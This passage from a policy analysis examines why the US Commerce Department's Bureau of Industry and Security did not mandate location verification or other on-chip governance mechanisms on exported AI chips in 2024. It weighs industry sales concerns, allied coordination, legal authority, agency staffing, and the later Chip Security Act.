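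The association also said that overseas markets made up more than 80 percent of US chip sales, and that China alone accounted for 35 percent in 2022. Companies use this revenue to fund the research that keeps them ahead of foreign competitors. The association quoted a December 2023 Commerce Department assessment acknowledging that export controls may leave companies with less money for research. Officials thus accepted the general argument, at least for export controls.

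However, these figures are a poor measure of what a mandate would have cost. They cover every kind of chip, including those in cars and phones. US controls already kept most chips under ECCN 3A090 out of China, so a new feature on those chips could hardly have threatened the 35 percent unless Chinese buyers also became suspicious of ordinary American chips. A mandate would mainly have put AI chip sales outside China at risk, and the association gave no figure for those sales.

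Any loss of customers would probably have mattered more than the cost of the engineering. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for running the servers that check locations is $12.5 million a year. A company that sells $10 billion of AI chips abroad each year would lose that much revenue if its foreign sales fell by 0.125 percent. The loss of profit would be smaller, but losing a few customers would still cost more than the servers.

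Those customers would have needed another supplier, however, and in early 2024 few foreign products were comparable to Nvidia's best chips. The association itself wrote that American and allied companies had historically dominated the design of AI chips. It was more worried about the longer term, when China might develop products "good enough" to replace American ones around the world.

### A trillion chips

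The association added that manufacturers ship more than a trillion semiconductors a year and that on-chip mechanisms were very unlikely to be able to track them. This is true, but nobody had proposed tracking them all. BIS and CNAS were concerned only with high-end AI chips, which would make up one in every 100,000 semiconductors even if manufacturers shipped 10 million of them a year.

Smuggled chips are fewer still. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is fewer than one in four million of the semiconductors shipped in those years, but enough computing power for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A regulator could therefore do a lot of good by tracking a very small part of the industry's output.

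The association's answer did not fit BIS's question well in other ways. BIS had given the fixed set as its example, which reports nothing to anyone. BIS was also asking about an exemption, under which buyers in most countries could have gone on buying ordinary chips and American companies might have regained some sales to China. The association did not say why it objected anyway, but it may have expected an optional feature to become compulsory, or doubted that Chinese customers would want the exempt chips.

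### Who else answered?

In question 2, BIS had asked whether there would be demand for chips with a built-in limit, and it seems to have received very little evidence. Nvidia does not appear to have published a reply to the question. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has more than 400 member companies, answered four of the other questions but skipped this one. It did make a similar argument about cloud computing in its *SIIA Response to BIS RFC on Export Controls* (2024). It said that if BIS required American cloud companies to report on their customers' AI models, customers would move to foreign providers that did not ask for this information. It also noted that several European governments wanted to depend less on American technology.

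The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies that do business with China, also did not address the question in its *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The comment is dated January 2023 but must be from 2024, because it discusses the October 2023 rules. But it does report that in the council's 2023 survey, 51 percent of members said they had lost sales because US-China tensions made customers unsure of continued supply. Some technology companies had lost sales because customers expected export controls that the government never imposed.

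This supports the association's view that suspicion alone can reduce sales. But the 51 percent is a share of companies and does not measure how much any of them lost. The customers were worried about losing their supply, not about surveillance. Those two worries overlap for an operating licence, but not for location verification.

RAND supplied technical designs, but the other research groups mostly wrote about different topics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) answered the question about cloud computing, and the CNAS experts answered the one about defining a data-centre chip.

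Chaudhry and Klein, writing for the Future of Life Institute, did discuss sales, and they expected the opposite of what the industry association had predicted. They argued that broad export controls treat harmless and dangerous uses in China alike, while hardware could restrict the dangerous ones. The government could then relax its restrictions on demonstrably low-risk Chinese customers, which would help American companies compete. They also thought their proposal was less likely to meet resistance because leading chips already had security hardware and companies would not face serious redesign costs, but the association had already objected five weeks earlier.

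BIS heard a warning from chip sellers and a more hopeful prediction from advocates, but neither included evidence from the foreign data centres that would have had to buy the chips.

### Could verification have increased sales?

CNAS had made the fuller case that verifiable chips could help exports, because BIS would no longer have to judge a buyer largely by its country. CNAS and the industry both worried that broad controls would lead to the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, but they disagreed about whether on-chip mechanisms would reduce or increase that risk.

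A mandate's effect on foreign sales would have depended on the buyer. In early 2024 an ordinary buyer in Japan or Malaysia needed no licence for an AI chip. A verifiable chip would have been no easier for that buyer to get, so the feature could only have discouraged the purchase. A buyer in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates did need a licence and might have received one more easily for a verifiable chip. A data centre in China would have benefited only if BIS had also relaxed its policy of normally refusing such sales.

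A mandate in 2024 could therefore have lost sales in open markets while gaining some in restricted ones. Most of America's allies were open markets, so the industry had some reason to expect a loss at first. The potential gains grew relative to the losses when BIS required licences for exports to more countries, as it did briefly on paper in January 2025 and again in November 2026. A Malaysian buyer, for example, now has more to gain from being able to prove where its chips are.

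CNAS's argument also supports an incentive, such as the market commitments CNAS had asked for, better than it supports a mandate. Under a mandate, the company would have to build the feature into every chip, and BIS could still refuse the sale.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have described the same benefit in two statements, neither of which obliges BIS to approve additional sales. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and bring in more international partners. In March 2026 the bill's lead sponsors wrote to the Commerce Secretary that new methods of preventing diversion would "open new markets", according to a press release from Senator Cotton's office (2026).

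The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also allow more exports without any new chip feature. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China. The H200 was already on the market. Better verification might make officials more willing to approve exports, but politics can change their policy much faster.

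### What happened when buyers became suspicious?

The clearest test of the industry's warning came from China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator asked the company to explain possible back doors and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips.

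The proposed Chip Security Act gave Chinese officials a reason to question the H20, even though Congress had not passed the bill and no US law required the chip to report its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association had predicted a similar reaction 18 months earlier. The council's survey had also found that customers could react to controls that did not yet exist.

Still, the summons is weak evidence about buyers in general. The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips, and a security scare would help with that. In January 2026 it nonetheless cleared three of the country's largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The Chip Security Act was still before Congress at the time. Chinese officials would probably not have approved the purchases if they had believed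 that American tracking made these chips too dangerous to use.

Buyers in countries such as Germany or India would be a better test, because American companies could sell more freely there and a mandate would have affected more of those sales. The technology trade association ITI (2025) warned that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free". American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that might seem more private. The Chinese chips could appeal to a buyer with modest computing needs. A company training a leading model would find it harder to give up speed, and it might not trust a Chinese chip any more than an American one.

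The CAIS Action Fund responds to the fear of surveillance by pointing out that, under the bill, companies rather than the government would prove where their chips were. Data centres without an internet connection could use audits. This would keep the government further from the customer's equipment, but a buyer that distrusts Washington may not be much happier about an American company collecting the information and passing it on.

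Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 in support of the Chip Security Act, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They predicted that tracking would bring higher sales, faster export approvals and larger deals, because sellers and officials would be more confident that chips were staying with their approved buyers. GeoComply, one of the six, said that honest buyers would be able to prove they were following the rules.

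NBC News noted that the signatories would likely benefit from new verification requirements. One of them, GeoComply, already checks customers' locations for streaming and betting services. Their prediction therefore deserves about as much trust as that of the chipmakers, who would have to meet the requirements. The companies did identify a real obstacle, since smuggling made some lawmakers reluctant to allow wider chip sales. But they could not commit BIS to approving more exports in return.

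CSIS, which had less of a direct commercial interest, also warned that a badly designed tracking law could reduce foreign trust in American technology, but it did not conclude that every such law would.

Nvidia's behaviour may be more informative than any of these predictions. In November 2026 it announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use its tracking software. It presumably did not expect to lose many of these customers. But Nvidia was under pressure from Congress and prosecutors, and it chose and controlled the tool. Customers who accept this software might still object to a mechanism designed by the US government. It is also too early to know how the requirement will affect sales.

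None of this evidence shows how many sales a mandate would have cost in 2024. A basic location check probably posed little risk to sales. An operating licence could have driven away more buyers, because they would have had to trust someone in another country to keep renewing it. A cautious official could have declined to require operating licences for this reason alone, but would have needed better evidence to reject location checks.

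### Why chipmaking tools needed allies

The Semiconductor Industry Association also complained that American companies had to follow controls that did not bind their foreign competitors. It credited BIS with trying to persuade allies to adopt similar rules, but said the results "fall well short of the rhetoric". Even governments that controlled the same listed products had not copied American restrictions on end uses and end users.

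An end-use restriction can cover a product that is not on any control list. For example, an ordinary component may need a licence if it is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. A Japanese supplier could sell the component to that factory when its American competitor could not. China would still get the component, and the American company would lose the sale.

Chipmaking tools were especially vulnerable to this problem because Japanese and Dutch companies make many of them. At a public briefing in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) explained that its first tool controls covered certain essential machines that only American companies produced, so it could act alone. For other machines, a Chinese factory could turn to suppliers such as Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines,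 which print circuit patterns onto chips.

The United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, but the three governments did not publish its terms. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did so for more of ASML's machines in September. In October, the US Bureau of Industry and Security revised its own tool controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and claimed authority over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts.

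Negotiations continued through 2024. American officials wanted allies to limit the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already owned, since the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. In September the Dutch government took over the licensing of the older ASML machines. In December BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more tools made abroad, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, among other countries.

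In its January 2024 comment, the US-China Business Council described the gaps that remained between American and allied controls after the first year. Japan and the Netherlands had no equivalent of the US limits on its citizens' work for Chinese chip factories, and they had looser rules on parts designed for controlled machines. It was also uncertain whether they would refuse licences as often as BIS did. According to the council, Chinese customs data showed no meaningful fall in imports of chipmaking tools from US allies. The council had reason to emphasise these differences because its members wanted looser American rules or stricter foreign ones, but a control on tools clearly loses much of its effect if another supplier can fill the order.

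### What would a chip rule have needed from allies?

The United States was in a better position to require a feature on AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD designed the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of them to its customers' designs. If a US rule had required a root of trust, Nvidia could have added it to the design, and Taiwan would not have needed to pass a law. A firmware mechanism might not have required any change to manufacturing.

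In June 2026 a coalition organised by FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, asked Congress for different measures on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It wanted Congress to require location verification for advanced AI chips, but to bring allied controls into line for certain lithography machines, according to FDD Action's press release (2026).

CNAS thought that putting on-chip mechanisms in all the most advanced AI chips would require cooperation from only a few countries, because the supply chain runs through a small number of allies. In the same report, it warned that on-chip governance would have limited effect without international support, and it recommended talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. These statements are consistent if the aim is to cover every advanced chip worldwide. But to track smuggled Nvidia chips, the government would mainly have needed Nvidia's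 cooperation.

Allies would have mattered more if their companies had started selling comparable AI chips without the American mechanism. Buyers who disliked the mechanism could then have switched suppliers, just as Chinese factories could with chipmaking tools. In 2024 this was mostly a future problem, because no allied company competed closely with Nvidia in large AI data centres. BIS could have tried to cover foreign designs through the foreign direct product rule, but that would have given companies another reason to avoid American technology.

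Huawei, which designs AI chips in China, was the more obvious competitor. No agreement among allies could have made it add an American mechanism, but allies could limit how many good chips it made. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) credits controls on the most advanced lithography machines, which depended on the Netherlands, with preventing China from making cutting-edge chips. By slowing Huawei down, those controls would also have made it harder for foreign buyers to reject American chips with a tracking feature.

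The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that this advantage would last. In January 2024 it cited a new Chinese-made chip in a Huawei phone as a sign of progress despite the controls. It also cited a market analysis in which Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of the equipment tenders from Chinese chip factories between January and August 2023. Even if a mandate had cost few foreign sales in 2024, it might have cost more as Chinese products improved.

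Allied governments also had authority over the data centres where many of the chips would run. An American company could have run a basic location check without a treaty by renting servers in Singapore and timing the replies from nearby chips. But if a chip failed the check, someone might have had to inspect the building, and American officials would have needed the host country's permission to do that.

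Local law could also limit what a data centre may report. A June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee, would require officials to explain how the rules apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep certain data within the country, and would allow different approaches where those laws make them necessary. Attestation would have needed more negotiation than location verification, because a signed statement about a customer's workload could contain much more information that such laws protect than a timed reply, which contains little.

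Control of the keys would have been the hardest thing to negotiate. Location verification would have required an ally to accept that an American company could confirm a chip's identity, which Nvidia can already do for its advanced chips. Operating licences would have required much more trust, because an American company or agency that held the only key could have let them expire at a German hospital or a Japanese defence laboratory. The German and Japanese governments could not have stopped Nvidia from adding the mechanism, but either could have told its public bodies to buy other chips.

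Washington could have offered allies a share of the keys, but it would then have lost the final say over renewals. It could also have offered them access to advanced AI models. Chaudhry and Klein suggested building on their prototype to lease such models to allies while keeping the allies' own data confidential. An ally might have been more willing to accept a chip that its owner could not fully control if the chip came with access to models that the ally could not otherwise get.

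There is no public sign that US officials had discussed on-chip governance mechanisms with allies by March 2024. At most, they may have expected allies to object and decided not to add another difficult request while still negotiating over chipmaking tools.

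## Did the Commerce Department have the legal authority and the staff?

In March 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could probably have required an on-chip mechanism on some exported AI chips, but it had no clear power to require one on chips that stayed in the United States. It would also have had to supervise the mandate with a small budget and about 11 officers abroad. Officials mentioned neither problem when they explained why they planned no mandate, so both reasons are inferred, although officials complained about money and staff in other contexts.

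### How a chip feature could become an export condition

BIS writes most of its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If an American company ships a chip to a reseller in Malaysia, that is an export. If the reseller sells it to a local data centre, that is an in-country transfer, and if the data centre sends it on to China, that is a re-export.

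ECRA contains no provision on chip design. But it directs the Commerce Secretary to require licences "or other authorizations" for controlled goods where appropriate, and it allows conditions on those approvals. BIS could therefore have approved a chip sale to the United Arab Emirates on the condition that the chips' location verification kept working. A buyer that switched off the verification would have broken US law, and BIS could have fined it or barred it from receiving more American goods.

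BIS could have used a licence exception to cover many sales at once. It could have required a licence for a destination but let exporters skip the application if their chips had the governance mechanism. Exporters would have certified that they met the terms, so BIS staff would not have had to review each shipment.

The legal argument for both methods is that if BIS can refuse an export, it can usually allow the export on terms that reduce the danger.

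Other parts of ECRA might have supported a broader rule, but less securely. The Secretary can require "measures for compliance" and, where feasible, the "identification of items" under control, and can take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. The government could have argued that a signed reply from a chip counts as identification, but chipmakers would have answered that Congress had labels and serial numbers in mind. BIS does impose small duties on listed goods even when they need no licence, such as a warning on the invoice about onward shipment, but requiring a company to redesign a processor would be a much larger demand.

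The chipmaker could also have cited *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic importance. The company might have struggled to get a court to hear its case, because ECRA exempts BIS's rules from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging federal regulations. BIS also does not have to propose a control before imposing it, as it noted in its October 2023 rule.

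ECRA gives some legal weight to worries about cost. Its statement of policy calls for export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Officials who took this seriously would have wanted an estimate of lost sales before placing a condition on allies' purchases. BIS had asked about cost and demand in question 2 and received almost no figures. The lack of figures was a reason to do a study, but it did not make a condition unlawful.

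BIS officials spoke as if they had ample legal power. In January 2024, a BIS enforcement official told a Senate committee that no other federal agency or country had such an extensive set of tools for enforcing export controls (Kurland, 2024). The list included inspections, subpoenas, arrests, fines, checks on foreign buyers and blacklists. Every item dealt with people, companies or shipments rather than with how a chip works.

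### Which chips would a condition have missed?

In October 2023 BIS required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to countries it had listed over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, except those it also counted as close partners. By default, it would approve sales unless the destination or the buyer's headquarters was in Macau or a country under an arms embargo.

The table shows what this meant for a condition on the most powerful chips.

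| Buyer in early 2024 | Licence needed? | Could BIS have attached a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| American data centre in Texas | No | No, because nothing leaves the country |
| Local company in Japan or Germany | No | Only after extending the licence requirement |
| Local company in Malaysia | No | Only after extending the licence requirement |
| Chinese-headquartered company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, but approval was unlikely |
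| Local company in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, and BIS would normally have approved the sale |
| Company in China | Yes | Yes, but BIS would normally have refused the sale |

A licence condition would have had the most effect in places like the United Arab Emirates, where BIS required licences and expected to grant them. It would not have applied to the Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller.

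Manufacturing in Taiwan widened the gap. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to Malaysia never enters the United States, so BIS needs the foreign direct product rule to control it. In October 2023 BIS applied the advanced-chip version of that rule to the same countries as the licence requirement. Some direct shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia could therefore have fallen outside US controls, and BIS would have had to extend both the rule and the licence requirement to attach a condition to them.

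BIS widened licensing twice without a new law from Congress. In January 2025 it required licences for most of the world, in the same rule that contained the question about ping times, and in November 2026 it extended the requirement to Malaysia and several other countries. This is strong practical evidence that BIS had the authority to widen licensing, although no court ruled on the January 2025 version before BIS dropped it.

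Widening the requirement would have forced Japan and Germany to accept licensing on chips they could previously buy freely, and it would have given BIS more applications to process. An exception for chips with the feature would have limited the extra paperwork, but only once manufacturers were selling such chips.

BIS could not use an export condition to regulate a sale in Texas, even if the buyer planned to smuggle the chips abroad. ECRA makes the smuggling illegal, but it gives BIS no obvious power over the earlier domestic sale. An export rule might still have changed chips sold to Americans, since a manufacturer may prefer to make one version for all customers. But the rule would not have required this, and the manufacturer could have switched the feature off for American customers.

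### Could emergency powers have filled the gap?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President regulate many transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents relied on it to keep export controls in force for most of the years between 1994 and 2018, when the older export-control law had lapsed. It can reach some business inside the United States, as when the Commerce Department used it to ban certain Chinese components in cars.

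But the act covers property in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest, and there may be no such interest when an American distributor sells a chip to an American data centre. The government could have argued that most of these chips come from a Taiwanese factory, and then set a condition on importing them. It would still have had to explain why an emergency about China's military justified changing a chip bound for a hospital in Ohio. A chip mandate would also have been harder to base on this law than the car rule was, because it would have added a part to American products rather than keeping suspect foreign parts out of them.

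The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers', pay domestic companies to expand production, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the information power in October 2023 to make AI developers report large training runs. He could probably have used it to make chipmakers describe their security features too, and he could have used the act's funding powers to help pay for better ones.

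Requiring the feature on all chips, including those sold domestically, would have been much harder to justify legally. The Defense Production Act lets the President allocate materials "upon such conditions" as national defence requires. But to control a civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. AI chips were scarce in early 2024, but the worry about smuggling was China's access to them rather than a shortage at the Pentagon. A president who wanted a mandate on domestic chips would have been much safer asking Congress for one.

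### The Senate's question in May 2024

Seven weeks after the BIS news conference, four senators released an AI roadmap, following months of forums and classified briefings (Stimers, Wooten and Serafino, *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap*, 2024). The roadmap, *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024), encouraged Senate committees to look into whether BIS needed new authorities to deal with AI, including the feasibility of on-chip security mechanisms for high-end chips.

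The roadmap left open whether BIS had the power. It combined a legal question with a technical one, which suggests the senators were unsure of both answers. It was only advice to committees, so BIS had no duty to respond.

Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy* notes that the senators wanted to work towards at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, with research on future high-end AI chips among the priorities. The Future of Life Institute responded by asking for some of the research money to go to BIS, so that the agency could develop and deploy on-chip mechanisms. The request was sensible because new legal authority would have done little for an agency that lacked the money to exercise it.

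### A small agency with old computers

BIS received $191 million in each of the two years before the White House asked for $223 million. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, which reported Estevez's request for the money, pointed out that a single F-35 fighter jet cost about $109 million. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Politico (2023) that BIS's budget had not changed in a decade while licence requests had doubled. She wanted a "more muscular" agency but planned to win support for a strategy before making a big budget request.

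BIS's workload had grown, and it included new kinds of work. In March 2020 BIS took over export controls on certain firearms from the State Department, and the controls on Russia and China followed. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, noted concern about how quickly BIS could identify and control emerging technologies.

BIS had few people to check on buyers abroad. Matthew Axelrod, its head of enforcement, said in September 2024 that it had about 11 officers overseas and would like more. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS had none in South America and sometimes flew agents there from the United States. In fiscal year 2023, the agency still carried out a record 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials verify that a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. If the overseas officers had done all of these, each would have made nearly three a week. Most of the goods they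 had to check were not AI chips.

BIS's computer systems were also inadequate. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agency's core systems dated from 2006 and had received only patchwork repairs since. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* described the agency's technology as "in a dreadful state" after decades of underinvestment.

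The shortage of technical knowledge was probably the most relevant. Estevez's team had little chipmaking experience, and a mandate would have needed people who could specify a secure feature and then try to break it. In June 2025 his successor asked Congress for $6 million for specialised engineers and technical experts, and for enough money to increase overseas officers from 12 to 30, according to Axios (2025). The next year's request was for another 40 officers abroad, according to Mondaq. These requests came from a different administration, but they suggest that the shortages of 2024 were real and lasted.

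### What would verification have demanded?

A manufacturer or contractor, rather than BIS, could have run the servers that verify chips' locations by timing their replies. The highest published estimate of the servers' cost is $12.5 million a year, which is about 7 percent of BIS's 2024 budget but almost two-fifths of the $32 million increase that the White House requested.

Deciding what to do with the results would have been the harder job. Suppose a million exported AI chips were each checked once a week, and one in a thousand compliant chips failed by mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would receive about 1,000 false alarms a week, or 52,000 a year, about 35 times the number of end-use checks it made in its record year.

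Counting data centres instead of chips makes the workload much more manageable. If the million chips sit in 500 data centres, and bad internet routes cause 2 percent of those to fail the check each month, BIS would have about 120 cases a year to look into. A second check or a phone call would settle many of them. Officials could have designed a system that their inspectors could handle, but they would have needed the expertise to do it.

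Officials would also have needed a register of who owned each chip, a rule for how many missed replies count as a violation, and a way for honest owners to appeal. If manufacturers ran the checks, BIS would have had to audit them.

Operating licences would have required far more, because the renewal service has to run day and night. The agency's core computer systems dated from 2006, and it could not have run such a service itself. It could have hired a contractor, but it would still have had to judge the contractor's security.

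The shortage of inspectors was also an argument for location verification. With 11 officers abroad, BIS could visit very few data centres, and it could have used automated checks to decide which ones to visit first. Lack of capacity plausibly explains why BIS did not write a mandate, but it does little to justify not trying out location checks.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress later tried to settle several of these questions by law. The first House version of the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, May 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The department would also have had a year to study stronger measures, such as checking workloads and changing how illegally acquired chips function. The study would have covered each measure's costs, effect on performance, new security holes, and how much an attacker would have to spend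 to defeat it at scale.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by voice vote, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro over alleged chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The revised bill set a one-year deadline and asked for reliable checks for diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable", in the wording Rehman quotes. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, said it had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

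In late June Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. The table compares it with the original.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A chip security mechanism, which could be an audit, within one year |
| Limit on what Commerce can demand first | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment | The same, and in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
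| Study before the first requirement | None | Report within 210 days, then a proposed rule within 270 days |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years; Commerce may require any it finds appropriate within two more |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules harm US competitiveness and national security and other export controls have not solved the problem of rival foreign chips |

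Over 13 months the bill moved closer to the position that Estevez took in March 2024. The original sponsors treated location verification as ready and had doubts only about stronger mechanisms. The June version requires Commerce to study even location verification first and recommend something feasible. The technology had advanced in the meantime, so its state is hard to use as an explanation for the delay. Newsroom America reported that by November a cosponsor was saying Nvidia had privately called the measures feasible.

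The June version also addresses most of the other doubts raised in 2024. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) calls for a cost analysis and does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware. The duty would fall on companies that design chips, so a pure manufacturer such as TSMC would be exempt, and it would not apply to chips in the United States.

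Congress could have extended the requirement to domestic sales, where BIS's power was weakest, but the sponsors chose not to propose that. This suggests that they either did not want a mandate for all AI chips or saw obstacles other than the law.

The bill then became part of a larger package. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The same week, China objected to a move to include three export-control measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

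The three measures are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking tools and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three bills to the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. An advocate quoted in *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to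 rein in chip sales?* (Marketplace, 2026) put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent.

If Congress enacted the June wording at the end of December, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report and until the end of that year to issue a final rule. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030.

### Does a new law mean BIS lacked the power?

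Congress often orders agencies to do things they could already do, so the Chip Security Act is not proof that BIS could not have acted in 2024. A law can set a deadline that an agency would not set for itself. It also binds later administrations, which matters for chip controls because BIS dropped the January 2025 rule within four months.

The June text supports this reading, because it would treat any violation as a violation of ECRA and leave the Commerce Department's other powers under ECRA intact. If BIS could already make an operating licence a condition of an export licence, it could still do so under the bill, which would not direct BIS to require a kill switch but would leave it free to do so.

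Some provisions seem to add power, or at least to remove doubt. The bill would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards the chips. These powers would be "in addition to" existing ones, but they overlap heavily with ECRA, which already lets the department obtain necessary information from American and foreign companies. Still, a court would find it harder to reject a rule based on the bill's more specific wording. The bill is therefore weak evidence that the department's authority to run a worldwide tracking system was uncertain, and almost no evidence that BIS lacked the power to attach a condition to a particular licence.

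In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a National Security Council official, said the Biden administration had given Congress technical assistance on a bill that could authorize BIS to restrict exports of AI software. He declined to say whether the White House supported the bill (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS does not appear to have asked for similar authority over chip features.
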